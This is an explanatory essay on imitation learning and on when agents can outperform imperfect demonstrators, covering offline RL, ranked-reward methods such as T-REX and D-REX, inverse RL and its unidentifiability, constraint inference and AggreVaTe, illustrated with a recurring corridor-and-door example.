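Suppose Anna and Ben each walk across a town to the same destination, and both cross the same bridge. Anna takes 4 steps to reach the bridge and 9 more to reach the destination. Ben takes 8 steps to the bridge and 5 after it. Both take 13 steps in total, so neither attempt deserves more weight. An agent that copied each half the time would also average 13 steps.

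Offline RL looks for the best continuation from each situation, whoever recorded it. It needs a reward for each step, which may come from the recording itself or from a later estimate, such as one inferred from attempts that somebody has ranked. It then works backwards with the rule

Q(s, a) = r + max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q is the expected return from taking action a in situation s, r is the reward for that step, and the last term is the highest Q available in the next situation, s′. With a reward of −1 per step, the bridge has a value of −5, because the shorter route from there, Ben's, takes 5 steps. At the start, Anna's road has a value of −4 − 5 = −9 and Ben's has a value of −8 − 5 = −13. The agent therefore takes Anna's road to the bridge and Ben's road from there, arriving in 9 steps, fewer than either of them ever took.

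Real demonstrations leave plenty of room for improvement. *NEEDLEWORK* (2026), which proposes a way of joining segments of robot recordings, uses 40 successful human demonstrations of moving a can, half from the best operators and half from the worst. The shortest took 98 steps, the median 227 and the longest 1,050.

The Q estimate for an action that appears rarely in the data may be far too high or far too low, and an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will favour those that are too high. The agent would soon discover the error if it could try the action, but it can't do so in offline RL. Most methods therefore either keep the agent close to the recorded actions or lower each estimate by a penalty that shrinks as the number of recorded examples grows.

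### When offline RL should beat cloning

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the theoretical guarantees for each method. The comparison depends on how well the data cover what the best policy does, which they measure with a number C*. For every situation and action, they divide how often the best policy takes that action there by how often it occurs in the data, and C* is the largest of these ratios. If a certain turn makes up 10% of the best policy's steps but 1% of the recorded ones, C* is at least 10. If the data come from the best policy, C* is 1.

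Their results cover tasks where the total return is at most 1, such as those with a single reward for success. Leaving out constants and logarithms, an agent falls short of the best policy by at most

cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + SH/N

offline RL: √(C*SH/N) + C*SH/N

where S is the number of possible situations, H the effective length of the task and N the number of recorded steps. With enough recordings, every term shrinks towards zero except the first one for cloning. For H = 100 and C* = 1.01, that term is 0.5, or half the maximum return, however many recordings there are.

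When C* is exactly 1, no method can do better than cloning in the worst case. Otherwise, the structure of the task matters. If an agent has to cross a wide hall to a narrow doorway, nearly any direction works in the hall, and the exact action matters only at the doorway. Offline RL can use the reward to find an acceptable direction, while cloning imitates whatever mixture of directions people took. This advantage disappears on a cliff path, where every step is critical. Offline RL also has an advantage when the agent will start from different positions than the demonstrators did.

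If noisy recordings include departures from the best route but still cover that route well, the shortfall for offline RL can grow with √H, where H is the length of the task. For cloning, the bound on the shortfall grows with H, even with the same amount of expert data. Making a task four times as long would then double the shortfall for offline RL and quadruple the bound for cloning. The noisy recordings help because they show what happens off the route and how to get back.

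Long tasks may also need several rounds of improvement. Suppose a few people wandered to the door beside the corridor, and nearly all turned back but one went through. Stepping towards the door would still have an advantage of about −2 if we calculated it from what people usually did next. Once a first round taught the agent to go through the door, the same step would have an advantage of +6. A method that improves on the recorded behaviour only once would not learn to take that step.

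Kumar and colleagues tested an offline method called conservative Q-learning (CQL), which keeps its estimates of future reward low, on a simulated robot arm with demonstrations from scripted programs. Cloning an expert script succeeded in 14.5%, 17.4% and 33.2% of attempts on three tasks. CQL, trained on an equal amount of noisier data that included failures, succeeded in 85.7%, 90.3% and 92.4%. When trained on the same expert data as the clone, CQL succeeded in only 23.5%, 49.7% and 51.9%, so most of the gain came from the noisier data. Even the results on expert data required careful tuning, without which CQL did about as well as cloning or worse.

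The results with human demonstrations were less encouraging. In four tasks with a simulated hand, tuned CQL scored higher than cloning at hammering (78.1% against 71.0%) but lower at opening a door (79.1% against 86.3%). The two were almost equal at handling a pen, and both failed completely at moving a ball. Scores varied enough between training runs that none of these differences is convincing.

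### Why human recordings are harder

Mandlekar and colleagues had already found a much larger problem in 2021. Their robomimic study compared cloning with CQL and with batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), an offline method that considers only actions similar to recorded ones. Some of the data came from people. The rest came from an RL program at various stages of training, so these data included both good and bad attempts.

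| Task and source of data | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, RL program | 64.7% | 68.7% | 75.3% | 1.3% |
| Can, one skilled person | 95.3% | 100% | 88.7% | 38.0% |
| Can, six people | 86.0% | 100% | 62.7% | 22.0% |
| Nut, one skilled person | 78.7% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 5.3% |
| Nut, six people | 52.7% | 78.0% | 14.0% | 0.7% |

BCQ outperformed cloning on the machine-made data but did worse than cloning on all the human data shown here. It did worst on mixed human data, even though such data should suit a method that can distinguish good actions from bad.

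The team then made the problem easier. For each of 100 starting positions, one operator recorded a success, with the can in the bin, and a failure, with the can thrown outside it. Plain cloning, which had no signal that half its examples were failures, succeeded in 64.0% of attempts. BCQ and CQL, offline methods that should easily learn to prefer the successes, reached only 44.7% and 6.0%. A method that combined estimates of value with a memory of earlier steps did best, at 75.3%.

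That result hints at one cause. As Mandlekar and colleagues point out, people respond not only to what is in front of them but also to what they have just tried and to the feel of the controls. A policy with memory can take some of this into account. Joining segments is also risky if two moments look alike in the recording but differ in some unrecorded way. If Ben's quick route from the bridge depended on a bicycle he had left there, Anna could not have taken that route.

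Another likely cause is that the reward arrived only when the task was complete, so the program had to work out which of several hundred steps had helped. Kumar and colleagues succeeded with similar rewards on scripted data, which suggests that the delayed reward isn't the whole explanation, but the delay may matter more when recordings are few and people's movements vary.

Mandlekar and colleagues called for tests of offline RL on human data, but not every later study included them. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) cites 2024 work in which cloning still did well on robomimic's human recordings, while Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from a desired return, was stronger on the machine-made ones. The 2025 study therefore used only the machine-made recordings in its robomimic experiments.

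More recent work has made progress by changing the reward. *SynIL* (Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that skilled movements are usually well coordinated, with the joints moving together in a few regular patterns. It cuts each recording into segments and measures how much of the movement a few such patterns can account for. It adds a term for the amount of movement, since otherwise standing still would score well, and converts the result into a reward for every step. An offline method called implicit Q-learning then clones the recorded actions, with weights that rise steeply with each action's estimated advantage.

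On robomimic's recordings from six people, the new policy moved the can in 94.0% of attempts and fitted the nut in 49.3%, compared with 56.7% and 24.0% for plain cloning by the same team. With a reward only for success, the same offline method achieved 67.3% and 16.7%, so most of the improvement came from the more detailed reward.

However, Mandlekar and colleagues' cloning with memory had reached 100% and 78.0% on the same two sets of recordings five years earlier. The comparison isn't exact, because the two teams trained and tested their policies differently, but it gives no reason to think that offline RL now outperforms good cloning on human data. Tanaka and colleagues also set one constant by checking their scores against true rewards, which somebody with only demonstrations would not have. They acknowledge that coordination is an imperfect sign of quality, because an often-repeated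 failure can be well coordinated and a successful recovery may look awkward. Their reward could therefore penalise the recoveries that ReTVL tries to keep.

### Actions that nobody took

None of these methods would find the door if the agent had only recordings of the man in the corridor. Every vote would be for the corridor, and there would be no walk through the door to give extra weight to and no segment beyond it to join to another. In Kumar and colleagues' terms, C* is infinite because the best policy takes a step towards the door that never appears in the data, so the guarantee for offline RL gives no useful bound.

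A neural network would still produce an estimate for the untried step, but nobody could check that estimate against the recordings. Two buildings could be identical except that the door is locked in one. The man walks the corridor in both, so the recordings are the same, and a program that learns only from them will treat both buildings alike. If it sends the agent to the door, the agent needs 4 steps where the door is open and 12 where it is locked. If it sends the agent along the corridor, the agent needs 10 steps in both.

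A floor plan might answer the question, or general knowledge about doors might make one answer more likely. An agent that could act for itself would only have to walk up to the door and try it, which would take two extra steps if the door were locked.

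## Can an agent infer what a flawed demonstrator wanted and do it better?

An agent that tries the door also needs a way to tell whether the new route is better, and recordings of people rarely include a score. Inverse reinforcement learning aims to infer one from the recordings. If the agent works out from the man's walks that he wants to reach the goal in few steps, it can score routes he never took. The corridor gets −10 and the door route −4, so by taking the door the agent can do what he wanted better than he did.

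Earlier methods seldom achieved this result, because they look for a reward under which the demonstrations are close to the best possible behaviour. Under such a reward, the man's 10-step walk would count as nearly perfect. A reward of zero everywhere would also fit, since it makes all routes equally good. To outdo the demonstrator, an agent needs some evidence of what makes one attempt better than another.

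### Learning a reward from ranked attempts

Brown and colleagues get that sign from a ranking. Their method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), has four steps:

1. Someone ranks a set of recorded attempts from worst to best. The recordings have to show the situations but not the actions.
2. The program cuts short pieces out of two attempts at a time and assumes that the piece from the higher-ranked attempt is the better one. A dozen recordings yield thousands of such pairs, though some of the labels will be wrong.
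3. A neural network gives every situation a score, and the program adds up the scores over each piece. If the better piece totals R₊ and the worse one R₋, the loss has the same form as in ReTVL, ln(1 + e^(−(R₊ − R₋))).
4. An RL program practises the task, using the network's scores as its reward.

Suppose the network must give every step the same score, w, and Ben's 10-step walk is ranked above one of his 16-step walks. The totals are 10w and 16w, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, at w = 0 and 0.05 at w = −0.5. At w = −0.5, the 10-step walk scores −5. The method can also extrapolate, as its name suggests, to a 4-step walk through the door that nobody has recorded, which would score higher, at −2.

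However, a network that penalised only backward steps would fit the ranking just as well, because Ben's 16-step walks contain three backward steps and his 10-step walk contains none. The 10-step walk would then have a perfect score, and the agent would have no reason to look for the door.

Brown and colleagues first tested T-REX on three simulated bodies that had to move forward as fast as possible. The demonstrators were RL programs at early stages of training. The team made eight sets of 9 to 40 demonstrations and ranked the demonstrations by their true scores. The agent beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight sets. In the other, which used a four-legged body, it covered a distance of 7.3, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration. In the weakest set for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the best demonstration covered 12.5, the T-REX agent covered 46.9, and an agent trained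 on the true reward covered 199. The HalfCheetah demonstrations showed a crawl, and the agent learned to crawl faster, so it had learned both the aim and some of the demonstrator's clumsy style.

The second test used eight Atari games, with 12 ranked demonstrations for each and the game score hidden from the network. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, for example, it scored 221, while the best demonstration scored 32. It failed in Hero, a maze game with several objectives, scoring 0 against the best demonstration's 13,235. These results slightly overstate T-REX's typical performance, because each comes from the best of three training runs.

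Two of the successes show that an agent can beat a demonstrator's score without having learned what the demonstrator wanted. In Q\*bert, the best demonstration scored 800 and the agent scored 32,346 by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. The learned reward predicted the true score poorly in that game. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games than for winning ones, and the agent still lost, though by less than the demonstrator.

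Results were weaker when people supplied the demonstrations. T-REX learned from 12 novice attempts at each of five games and beat the best novice in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. In Ms Pacman it scored 551 against the best novice's 1,360, and in Montezuma's Revenge it scored 0 against 2,600. Both games involve navigating a maze while balancing several aims.

The team also had online workers rank the earlier, machine-made attempts by watching pairs of videos. The majority's choice agreed with the true scores for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

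### Rankings made with noise

Old recordings often come without a ranking, and demonstrations of similar quality are hard to rank. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, a method that produces a ranking automatically. D-REX first clones the demonstrator, then runs the clone at several noise levels. At 25% noise, for example, the clone takes a random action a quarter of the time. Random actions usually make the clone perform worse, so D-REX ranks attempts with less noise above attempts with more. It then applies T-REX to this ranking.

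Partly trained programs again supplied the demonstrations, one for each of two simulated robots and ten for each of seven Atari games. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5, compared with averages of 3.7 for the demonstrations and 8.6 for the plain clone. Its score of 22,544 in Q\*bert came from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

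| Test | Demonstrations per task | Best demonstration beaten |
|---|---|---|
| T-REX, simulated robots | 9 to 40, ranked by true score | 7 of 8 sets |
| T-REX, Atari | 12, ranked by true score | 7 of 8 games |
| T-REX, Atari | 12, ranked by online workers | 5 of 8 games |
| T-REX, Atari, human novices | 12, ranked by true score | 3 of 5 games |
| D-REX, simulated robots and Atari | 1 or 10, unranked | 8 of 9 tasks |

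Adding noise shows only which parts of the demonstrator's behaviour are better than chance. In the corridor, a noisy clone takes more backward steps and more time, so the network would learn that both are bad, and the method can correct slips of this kind. But a clone of this man reaches the door only through random actions. Visits to the door would therefore be more common in the low-ranked attempts, and the network might learn that the door is bad too, which would reinforce the man's habit of not using it.

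Brown, Goo and Niekum also prove a condition under which an agent is certain to beat the demonstrations' average. It applies when the learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation:

best possible return − demonstrator's return > e + 2d/(1 − γ)

Here d is the largest error in the learned reward for any situation, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. The term e measures how much the situations the agent visits differ from those the best policy visits. If γ is 0.99 and the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.01, the last term is 2. An agent that optimises well is then sure to beat a demonstrator who falls 5 points short of the best, but may not beat one who falls 1 point short. The worse the demonstrator, the more error the condition allows. In practice, nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward.

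The same paper explains that rankings help because each comparison rules out every reward that would reverse it. If the comparisons were random, each would halve the range of possible rewards, and seven would remove 99% of it. Real comparisons are likely to remove much less because they all come from variations on one person's habits.

### Adding curiosity

A third method encourages the agent to leave the demonstrated path. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, call it Imitation Learning with Double Exploration, or ILDE. It needs neither rankings nor the true reward. The agent practises with a reward made of three parts:

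- an imitation reward, which is high when a second program cannot tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's;
- a curiosity reward, which is high where a model trained on the demonstrations fails to predict what happens next;
- an exploration bonus for situations unlike the others in the agent's recent attempts.

In tests on six Atari games, the demonstration was only the first tenth of a trained program's play before it lost its first life. ILDE's average score beat the program's in all six games and was 5.33 times as high overall. Scores varied greatly between training runs, so the narrowest win, in StarGunner, could be due to chance.

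Most of the gain seems to have come from the curiosity reward. Without the imitation reward, the agent still scored 4.71 times as much as the demonstrator. It scored 0.64 times as much without the curiosity reward, and 0.37 times as much with the imitation reward alone. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ILDE assumes seeking novelty helps with the task. It does in many Atari games, because a player who survives and advances keeps seeing new things. On simulated robots, the improvement over a method based on curiosity alone was smaller, and in one case almost zero (998 against 997).

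ILDE also comes with a mathematical guarantee, which covers less than one might expect. It concerns the loss

expert's return − agent's return − λ × curiosity reward

for the reward function that makes the agent look worst, where λ sets the weight of curiosity. Regret is the total amount by which the agent's loss exceeds that of the best policy for this combined aim. Over T attempts, the bound on it grows roughly as T^(2/3), plus a term for the error that comes from having few demonstrations. Leaving that term aside, the average regret halves when the agent makes eight times as many attempts.

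But a policy can do well on this loss by collecting curiosity reward while scoring below the expert. Zhao and colleagues present better-than-expert performance only as a conjecture, and they say their analysis doesn't apply directly to the version they tested.

### A mistake or a hidden reason?

A curious agent would soon go through the door. Whether it should depends on why the man doesn't. He may have overlooked the door, or he may know that opening it sets off an alarm. Suppose the alarm costs 20 points. Here are two complete accounts of him, each with a reward and a planner that turns it into actions:

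| | He overlooks the door | He knows about the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | −1 per step | −1 per step, −20 for opening the door |
| Planner | best route that uses no doors | best route |
| From the start | takes the corridor | takes the corridor (−10 against −24) |
| From the door | turns back | turns back (−11 against −23) |
| From beyond the door | walks on to the goal | walks on to the goal |
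| Best route for an agent serving him | the door | the corridor |

The two accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, so recordings made in this building can't show which is right, however many there are. If the agent wrongly believes the first, it sets off the alarm to save six steps, while wrongly believing the second makes it waste six steps on every trip. Ranking his walks wouldn't help, because the shorter ones rank higher under both accounts and none of the walks goes through the door.

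This is an instance of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that, for any reward and any behaviour, some planner reconciles the two. They treat a planner p as a function that maps a reward R to a policy, so p and R together fit the demonstrator if p(R) is the policy π that he actually follows. The proof takes p to be the planner that returns π for every reward.

Such a planner is absurd as a description of a person, but a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and show that three absurd pairs are among the simplest:

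- The man wants nothing at all, and his planner always gives out π.
- He gets one point for each action that he in fact takes, and he chooses whatever earns the most points immediately.
- He loses one point for each action that he in fact takes, and he chooses whatever earns the fewest.

Running a planner and reward function that fit the demonstrator's behavior produces the demonstrator's policy, so the program for such a pair can't be much shorter than the program for the policy itself. Each absurd pair needs only the policy plus a few lines of code, so its length is close to the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that reversing both the planner and the reward function of a sensible pair produces the same behavior and adds almost nothing to the program's length. For example, a man who wants to hurry and plans well behaves exactly like one who wants to dawdle and plans as badly as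 possible.

These proofs assume a programming language in which such operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the account most people would accept is considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify all of a person's biases and their sizes. They point out that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions. If they are wrong about the length, the sensible account might be as simple as the absurd ones, but its reversed version would still be equally simple.

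Whatever the agent does, its loss would be at least half the largest possible loss under some reward consistent with the demonstrator's behaviour.

Their poker example shows that the problem arises in ordinary situations. Alice holds a very strong hand, and Bob is betting as if his were even stronger. She calls. Perhaps she wants to win his money and thinks her cards probably beat his. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The call fits both goals, even though one requires her to win the hand and the other requires her to lose it. Someone who could see how Alice reached her decision might be able to tell which goal she had, but only if they knew what the steps in her reasoning represented.

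People nevertheless guess each other's goals all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they err. Several lines of research have tried to give agents similar assumptions.

### Assuming that costly errors are rare

The most common assumption is that people make an error less often the more it costs them. The Boltzmann model expresses this as

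P(a | s) ∝ e^(βQ(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The number β says how rational the person is. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes nearly certain.

This works well for slips. A backward step adds two steps to the man's route, so with β = 1 and only two directions to choose from, he should step backward with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 12%. That is close to the 10% in the earlier example, and the agent would correctly conclude that he is heading for the goal.

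This inference works badly when the demonstrator has a blind spot. If the door has no alarm, using it gives a return of −4, and a man with β = 1 would choose the corridor with probability 1/(1 + e⁶), or 0.25%. If the door has an alarm, the best he could do after stepping up to it is turn back, for a return of −12, so he would choose the corridor 88% of the time. One walk down the corridor therefore multiplies the odds of an alarm by about 350. Even if the agent assumes a very erratic man, with β = 0.1, ten walks multiply the odds by about 80. If he takes the corridor only because he has never noticed the door, the agent will become almost certain of an alarm that doesn't exist.

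*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives a more familiar example. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most of us would say that the student misjudged the time. The Boltzmann model doesn't represent such misjudgements, and can't be used to distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

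Simulations suggest that a wrong model of the demonstrator can harm reward inference more than the demonstrator's own errors. In *Human irrationality*, simulated people's biases made the inferred reward far less accurate when the program used a Boltzmann model that left them out than when it knew about them. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward, unaware of another farther away. Using the Boltzmann model, the program inferred that the distant reward was not much better.

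Estimating β for each person helps, but *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that the estimate can't always account for systematic bias. This makes sense, since β changes how often a person errs, not in which direction.

Two papers analyze mathematically how errors in the model of the demonstrator affect the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly how a demonstrator can depart from the Boltzmann model and two other standard models without making the inferred reward wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) is more encouraging. It gives conditions under which a better model of the person always yields a better estimate of the reward, and in simulations where those conditions were likely to hold, small errors in the model caused only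 small errors in the inferred reward.

### Learning how a person errs

A program could learn a demonstrator's bias from data instead of assuming it. Shah and colleagues tried this with twelve simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds. Some discounted the future too steeply, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half also acted partly at random. A neural network learned to imitate how each one planned, and the program then searched for the reward that best explained that demonstrator's behaviour.

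The team tried two ways around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. In one, the program first learned the planner separately, using 7,000 tasks whose rewards it knew. In the other, it knew no rewards, but the network started as a nearly optimal planner and then adjusted to the data. The scores measure how much an ideal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward, averaged over all twelve demonstrators.

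| How the program modelled the demonstrator | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed the Boltzmann model | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned planner and reward together, from a near-optimal start | 86.4% |
| The same, without the near-optimal start | 2.6% |

The last row is roughly what one would expect from the theorem. Without some reason to think the demonstrator was competent, the program could not tell whether the demonstrator was seeking something or avoiding it, and the rewards it inferred were nearly useless.

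Learning the planner also reduced performance. When the demonstrator planned perfectly, replacing the network with an exact planning program raised the share from 87% to 98%. Shah and colleagues, who tested no human demonstrators, concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases. Their detailed results are more mixed, because the exact program did very badly with some of the random demonstrators and averaged only 71.9% over all twelve.

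Observing the man on tasks with known rewards could help the agent tell whether he avoids the door because of an alarm or just overlooks it. If he also walks past useful doors in buildings without alarms, he probably overlooks doors. This inference assumes that he plans the same way in every task, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption, since people may have different habits for different tasks.

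### Treating avoidance as a rule

The opposite approach treats the reward as known and assumes the demonstrator is obeying rules the agent can't see. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) start with a simple reward, such as reaching the goal quickly, and look for the forbidden situations or actions that best explain why people don't take the route that earns the most reward. They tested the method on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle.

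As *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the procedure, the program starts with no constraints and keeps adding whichever one most increases the probability of the demonstrations. The calculation usually treats a route's probability as proportional to e raised to its return. If the route through the door is worth −4 and the corridor is worth −10, the predicted chance that the man takes the corridor is only 0.25%. If the door is forbidden, that chance rises to 100%. Forbidding the door therefore makes each recorded walk about 400 times more probable, so the program adds that rule.

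If a demonstrator never uses a door, an agent that infers constraints from his behaviour can conclude that the door is forbidden, even if he only overlooked it. This kind of inference assumes that the reward is known and that the demonstrations obey the true constraints, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. Many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, so most methods fix the reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits the demonstrations.

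*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a newer version, in which an agent looks for the best policy that the current constraints allow. A second program then redraws the constraints to separate the situations the agent visits from those the expert visits, and the two steps repeat. If the agent finds a real improvement, it will visit situations that the expert never did, and the redrawn constraints will tend to forbid them.

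This error is a cautious one. In the corridor, inferring a rule that doesn't exist adds six steps to each trip, while missing a real one loses 14 points. Constraint inference therefore suits tasks where demonstrators are skilled and violations are serious, but it leaves the agent much less chance of outperforming the demonstrators.

### Asking, and being taught

Asking the man about the door would often be simpler. Suppose the agent thinks the two explanations are equally likely. Going through the door would then score −14 on average, so without asking, the agent should take the corridor, which scores −10. If it asks and gets a true answer, it can use the door half the time and the corridor otherwise, for an average of −7. Asking improves the average score by 3, so it is worthwhile if it takes less than three steps' worth of time.

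An answer is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies. The agent has to assume that the man is honest and knows whether there is an alarm, which he may not if he has never noticed the door. This is still a much smaller assumption than a full theory of his errors.

An agent can also ask for a demonstration. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a program that chooses the start and end points of the next demonstration to reduce its uncertainty about the constraints. In our building, it might ask the man to start at the door and go to the spot just beyond it. If he walks all the way round by the corridor, he almost certainly saw the door, which suggests that he can't go through it.

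Asking about everything takes a lot of work. Brown and colleagues note that T-REX needs at most 66 comparisons to rank 12 attempts, while an earlier method used 3,400 during training. The earlier method beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games, but its demonstrations were far better than T-REX's and so harder to beat.

A demonstrator who knows that the agent is learning may offer the information without being asked. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. They prove that the best demonstration in such a game sometimes differs from the best way to do the task.

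In their example, a person first makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so an expert working alone would make two staples. But a robot that takes two staples as an expert's choice would conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

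If a demonstrator chooses a worse action in order to teach, an agent that treats the choice as a mistake and corrects it loses the information she meant to convey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared expert and instructive demonstrations in a simulated navigation task with 500 different rewards. An expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about other places. An instructive one visited several good areas, and the robot then did better from new starting points.

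*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, suggests that people may find it easier to do a task well than to teach it optimally, because a teacher also has to think about how the robot learns.

An agent may not know whether a person is trying to teach it or just doing a task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse to mistake a teacher for someone just doing a task or the reverse. Suppose a robot thinks walking on the grass is equally likely to be allowed or banned, and then sees a person use the pavement. Someone who is just walking would be equally likely to use either surface if both were allowed, so the robot should put the chance of a ban at two in three. A teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, to show this, so a robot that believes it is watching a teacher will be certain of a ban.

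Milli and Dragan prove that a robot does at least as well when it takes a teacher literally as when it treats an ordinary person as a teacher. The proof assumes that people who try to teach a literal robot do no worse than if they hadn't tried. The results of a grid-world experiment with 60 people were consistent with this. The literal robot even did slightly better with the people who had a reason to teach, though the difference could be due to chance. The team suspects that people vary in how much they teach.

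In the corridor, a helpful man might walk up to the door, point at the alarm and turn back before going the long way round. That walk takes 12 steps instead of 10, but only this walk shows the agent why he avoids the door. A program that ranked his walks by length would put it near the bottom, and a clone would learn to visit the door occasionally for no reason.

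## How does an agent test a demonstrated action against its own trials?

Suppose the door has no alarm, and the agent has a score it can trust, which takes off one point per step. The agent can then find out about the door by trying it, but the result depends on what it does afterward, and the simplest test gives the wrong answer.

In that test, the agent changes one action and then does what the demonstrator would do. Stepping to the door adds 2 steps (12 instead of 10) because the demonstrator would turn back there. An agent at the start therefore keeps to the corridor, even though going through the door once there would save 8 steps (3 instead of 11).

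### The performance difference lemma

A formula called the performance difference lemma shows how such tests add up. Let J be a policy's expected total cost, which here is the number of steps. For an old policy and a new one,

J(old) − J(new) = E[A(s₁, a₁) + A(s₂, a₂) + … + A(s_T, a_T)]

The situations s and actions a come from an attempt by the new policy, A is each action's advantage over the old policy, and E means the average over many attempts. The new policy's gain is the sum of its advantages over the old one in the situations the new policy visits. This is exact for any two policies.

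To see why, let the new policy take the door route for a few steps and then hand over to the man's policy:

| Steps before handing over | Steps the man's policy then needs | Total | Steps saved by handing over later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | |
| 1 (to the door) | 11 | 12 | −2 |
| 2 (through the door) | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 (at the goal) | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Each entry in the last column is the advantage of the step that the new policy added. The entries sum to 6, the difference between 10 steps and 4. The general proof works the same way for any attempt. It moves the handover one step at a time, so the totals in between cancel out.

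Researchers usually credit the lemma to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Howard's work from 1960, and uses a version with the roles reversed. This version adds up differences over the situations the old policy visits, but values each action as if the new policy took over afterwards. The man visits only the start and the corridor, and the two policies disagree there only at the start. For an agent that goes through doors, the door route takes 4 steps from the start and the corridor takes 10, so that decision accounts for the whole gain of 6. An agent could therefore spot the improvement without leaving the man's path, provided it already knew how well it would do at the door.

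### One step of improvement

If the agent always chooses an action whose advantage over the demonstrator's policy is zero or more, no term in the lemma's sum is negative, so the agent does at least as well as the demonstrator. One-step improvement means choosing the action with the highest advantage in every situation.

In the corridor, it changes the agent's behaviour only at the door. An agent that began there would now need 3 steps instead of 11. But stepping to the door has an advantage of −2, so an agent that began at the start would never go there and would still need 10 steps.

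Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, turned this idea into a training method called AggreVaTe, short for Aggregate Values to Imitate. Each round works as follows:

1. The agent performs the task up to a randomly chosen moment. In the first round, the demonstrator does this part.
2. The agent tries some action.
3. The demonstrator takes over and finishes the attempt, while the program records the total cost from the tried action onwards.
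4. The agent trains on all the records so far to choose the action with the lowest expected cost.

DAgger records only what the demonstrator would have done, so it counts every disagreement equally. Ross and Bagnell point out that this can fail on a cliff road. Once a car has gone over the edge, the demonstrator would keep the wheel straight, which is very easy to copy, so an agent that drives off at once agrees with the demonstrator nearly all the time. AggreVaTe would record a large penalty for the fall.

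Its guarantee, after many rounds, is

J(agent) ≤ J(demonstrator) + Tε

Here ε is the average extra cost per decision of the best policy the agent could learn, compared with one that always picks the lowest-cost action, assuming the demonstrator finishes the attempt. The proof assumes costs between 0 and 1 per step, unlimited trials in each round, and a learning method that in the long run does as well on the records as the best single policy available to it.

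This bound promises only to match the demonstrator. Chang, Brantley and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*, give a form that shows when the agent does better:

return(agent) ≥ return(demonstrator) + Tε′

where ε′ is the highest average advantage over the demonstrator that any policy open to the agent could achieve, in the situations the agent visits during training. If the agent is able to copy the demonstrator, ε′ is at least zero. It is positive if some available policy improves on the demonstrator's actions on average in those situations. An agent that stays in the corridor gets no such gain, since no single change there helps.

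The demonstrator's continuation made the door look worse than it was, but it can also make a route look better than it is for the agent. In another example from Ross and Bagnell, a skilled driver takes a short, narrow road with a cliff on either side. The agent could never stay on that road, but it could manage a longer, safer one. AggreVaTe scores the narrow road by how well the skilled driver would do on it, so the agent takes it and eventually falls.

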